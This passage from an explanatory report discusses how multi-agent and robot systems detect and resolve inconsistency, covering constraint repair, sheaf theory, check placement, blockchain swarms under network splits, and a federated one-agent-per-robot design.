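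Making one agent responsible for each repair would avoid the duplicate deletions, but that agent would still have to choose what to change, which can be difficult even if it can see the whole system. Suppose many robots share two radio channels, and certain pairs must use different ones. The agent can check whether this is possible by assigning channel 1 to one robot, assigning channel 2 to the robots that must differ from it, and continuing until two requirements clash or every robot has a channel. The time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

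If the requirements clash, the smallest repair is to drop the fewest that will remove the conflict. Finding them means splitting the robots into two groups so that as many of the listed pairs as possible are separated, which is the maximum cut problem. With five robots and all ten pairs listed, the best split is three and two, which separates six pairs, so four requirements must be dropped. Symmetry makes that case easy, but fifty robots can be split in more than 500 trillion ways, and finding the best split is NP-hard.

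NP-hardness describes the worst case, and approximate searches often work well in practice, as in map merging. A more basic problem is that the smallest repair may be wrong, because an unclosed map loop does not show which measurement to change.

Detection can also be expensive. For n variables with d possible values each, an exact check takes roughly

n × d^(w + 1)

steps, where w is the *treewidth*, a measure of how densely the constraints connect the variables. A pipeline of 100 agents, each with one variable and ten options, has a treewidth of 1 and needs about 10,000 steps. Five agents that all constrain one another have a treewidth of 4 and need about 500,000. For Internet routing, even deciding whether a stable outcome exists is NP-complete. It is therefore usually better to prevent a conflict, or catch it before anyone acts on it, than to plan on repairing it later.

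### Sheaf theory as a common language

Sheaf theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when local data fit together into a whole. Schmid (2025), in *Applied Sheaf Theory For Multi-agent Artificial Intelligence (Reinforcement Learning) Systems*, sets out the standard definition. A sheaf assigns a set of possible data to each region of a space, along with a way to restrict data to a smaller region. It must satisfy two conditions:

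- Locality: if two descriptions of the whole match on every part, they are the same description.
- Gluing: if descriptions of the parts match wherever the parts overlap, they come from a description of the whole.

Temperature maps satisfy both. If several robots map overlapping areas of a building and agree on the overlaps, their maps join into exactly one map of the building.

Heng uses the two conditions, locality and gluing, to distinguish missing information from pieces that do not fit together. When locality fails, different situations look the same to the whole team, and the look-alike theorem applies. When gluing fails, the agents' pieces match on every overlap, but no possible whole contains them all.

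A shared budget is an example of failed gluing. Suppose the limit is 10 and two agents each spend 6. Their records do not overlap, so they do not disagree, but no permitted state of the team contains both amounts. A ledger solves this by overlapping with both records. It must list both amounts and keep their sum within 10, so no permitted ledger matches two records of 6.

Gluing does not make the data true, for example if every agent records a budget that somebody has since cut.

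Sheaves can also describe how agents reach agreement. *The Cartan-Topos Protocol* (Hernández and Sánchez-Soto, 2026) describes a method in which neighbours translate their private data into a shared form, measure the difference, and each correct part of it. Suppose A records a length as 4 m, while B measures in half-metres and records the same length as 10, which is 5 m. After one round with a step size of 0.4, A's record changes to 4.4 m and B's to 9.8 half-metres, or 4.9 m. The gap halves each round, and both records settle at 4.8 m.

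If both had used metres, they would have settled at 4.5 m. The method favours B here only because B uses smaller units, so it can make agents consistent without weighting their evidence sensibly. A designer would have to choose the units or weights carefully, as with the weights in federated learning.

So far, sheaf theory mainly adds a common language, in which a missing ledger and a loop that does not close are the same kind of failure. The results about trees, loops and budgets come from older work in databases and other fields, and Heng's experiments use ordinary checks that need no sheaf theory. In one experiment, four programs that each modelled part of an aircraft had to agree on shared values. Heng's general software succeeded in all 86 cases, but so did a classical method that repeats the calculations until the values stop changing.

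Recent proposals claim more than their evidence supports. Hernández and Sánchez-Soto (2026), in *A Categorial and Sheaf-Theoretic Semantics for Autonomic Component Ensembles*, model a society of robots as a sheaf and treat its failures as measurable obstructions to gluing. *The Cartan-Topos Protocol* calls geometric consensus a universal foundation for multi-agent systems. Neither abstract reports a trial with robots. Schmid's work is a research plan that leaves application and evaluation to a final six-month phase. The lack of evidence doesn't count against the mathematics, but engineers would need to know whether these methods find failures that simpler checks miss, and how much effort they take.

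### Where to put the check

One option is for every member to reconcile only with a hub that holds the shared data. The overlaps then form a tree, so pairwise checks are enough, but the hub sees all the shared data, which members of a federation may not accept. Removing loops from a map also leaves a tree, but a tree of measurements is always consistent, even if every measurement is wrong.

Designers can also restrict what each component may do. Examples include the Gao–Rexford conditions, fixed spending quotas and the priority of collision advisories. Components then need few or no extra messages while they run, and they reveal little about themselves. However, the restrictions rule out some harmless choices along with the harmful ones. Somebody must also prove in advance that the rules are safe, and everyone must follow them.

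A check at commit, such as a ledger or version check, examines each action just before it takes effect. Components can plan freely, and the check catches conflicts before they cause harm, but every action has to wait for an answer. According to Heng, two components can skip this check and safely work in parallel if neither changes anything that the other reads or changes. That condition isn't met if an engineer may revise a beam that an estimator is pricing. The estimator could wait for the final design, which takes longer, or start at once and let the software recheck the version before accepting the price, which risks wasted work. The estimator could also quote a price for one named version of the design.

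Monitoring while the system runs suits components that cannot stop for approval, such as aircraft in flight. It can also catch changes that somebody later undoes. But a monitor detects a problem only after it has started, and somebody or something must then respond in time. For instance, Waymo's new alert is useful only if staff act on it.

Noisy data make false alarms likely in a large system. If a loop test wrongly rejects 5% of sound loops, a team with ten independent loops has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are statistically independent. A looser threshold would reduce false alarms but let more real errors through.

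A check at commit seems the best default for spending and other actions that are hard to undo, if the components can reach it. Local rules are safer where connections are poor or members are secretive.

### When the network splits

A shared ledger is less reliable when robots lose contact. Simionato, Strobel and colleagues simulated this in *Analysis and Mitigation of Inconsistencies in Blockchain-Enabled Robot Swarms* (2025). Each robot kept its own copy of a blockchain, a ledger made of blocks of entries, and the swarm was set to add a block every 15 seconds. Robots that drifted apart could add different blocks to their copies. When they met again, they kept the version with the higher score, usually the longer one, and discarded the other.

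This is dangerous if the robots have already acted. In a rescue, one version of the ledger might record a vote to save person A first, while another records a vote to save person B first. The swarm would then split, possibly leaving too few robots in either place to carry anyone.

A robot can reduce the risk of acting on inconsistent information by waiting until several more blocks, called *confirmations*, have followed the one it wants to act on. In simulations, robots wandered around a 1.9 m by 1.9 m arena and could communicate only within 0.1 m. To reach about an 80% probability of acting on consistent information, a swarm of eight needed three confirmations, which took about 100 seconds, and a swarm of 24 needed six, which took about 120 seconds.

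Simionato and colleagues then had each robot track the age of its latest block. If the block was more than 45 seconds old, the robot raised its communication range to 0.5 m until it had caught up. In a swarm of 16 robots waiting for four confirmations, this raised the probability of consistency from about 74% to 84% and cut the average wait from 97 to 81 seconds. The robots used the longer range only 7% of the time, which saves battery power. These results come from one simple arena with a very short normal range, so they may not apply to other swarms.

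The alarm detects copies that are out of date, but not copies that have split and are still growing. Under the swarm's rules, a robot that has added a block must wait for a number of further blocks equal to half the swarm's size before it can add another. In a swarm of 16 that means eight blocks, so an isolated group of seven will eventually stall. But it could add up to seven blocks first, enough to give a decision four confirmations. Its ledger would look up to date throughout, although the rest of the swarm might later discard it.

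Better alarms cannot remove the underlying conflict. According to the *CAP theorem*, a distributed system can guarantee at most two of three things: that all members have the same data, that the system always responds, and that it keeps working when the network splits. Suppose a team with four tool calls left divides into two groups that cannot communicate. If both groups may keep making calls, they could exceed four in total, but if they must wait for each other, they may leave needed calls unused. Quotas fixed before the split avoid this choice, since each group can safely use its own members' shares.

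Some ledgers keep both versions and merge them when the groups meet. That works well for collecting observations, which can all be true at once. It is less useful for deciding whom to rescue first, because the merged ledger may still contain two conflicting decisions.

### One accountable agent per robot

After a failure, investigators have to work out who decided what. This is harder if each robot contains several agents that negotiate with agents in other robots. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) propose in *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* that a fleet treat each robot as one accountable agent, however many programs it runs.

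Suppose robot A is carrying a package and needs robot B to open a secured door. A finds B in a shared registry of what each robot can do and sends it a request. B decides under its own rules whether to accept, because being allowed to send requests doesn't let A command B. If B then asks robot C for help, A gains no authority over C. A robot that runs into trouble first tries to recover alone, then asks another robot, then the fleet's software, and finally a person.

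In simulation, Qin and colleagues compared this design with a central controller and with a design that divides every robot into four agents. They ran each design 100 times with four robots.

| | One agent per robot | Central controller | Four agents per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 93% | 94% | 84% |
| Decisions traceable to the responsible robot or supervisor | 94% | 69% | 53% |
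| Failures resolved by the robot itself or another robot | 89% | 51% | 80% |
| Conflicting claims to authority per run | 1.0 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| Time to reassign or escalate a failed task | 3.0 s | 2.1 s | 5.2 s |

The second row is weaker evidence than it looks. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture guarantees a high score on this measure. A central controller is also easy to identify, but it often earns no credit on the measure because the controller may obscure which robot made the request. The team built both rival designs itself, and the simulation lost no messages. The abstract overstates the advantage in containing failures, with an effect size of 4.88 standard deviations, while the detailed results show 1.44 against the central controller and 0.48 against the four-agent design.

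A coordination service can become a point of failure. In a further test, removing the shared registry cut the share of completed tasks from 95% to 46%, and from 95% to 20% in the door scenario, because robots could no longer find out what the others could do. These runs had no registry from the start, so they do not show what would happen if it failed halfway through a task. A backup copy would help, but the two copies could become inconsistent after a network split.

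Safeguards can also block useful work. When Qin and colleagues removed the check on whether robots trusted each other, the share of tasks completed rose from 95% to 97% because the check no longer stopped legitimate requests. Conflicting claims to authority also rose, from 1.2 to 1.7 per run. The gain in completed tasks is small enough to be chance, but a designer should still count refused requests as a drawback.

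Clear accountability makes it easier to find a faulty robot, but it does not prevent a collision between two robots that each made a reasonable and fully documented decision. It could also lead investigators to blame one robot for a failure of the whole team. Investigators also need records of what each robot could see, like the flight recordings from Überlingen, for the replacement test.
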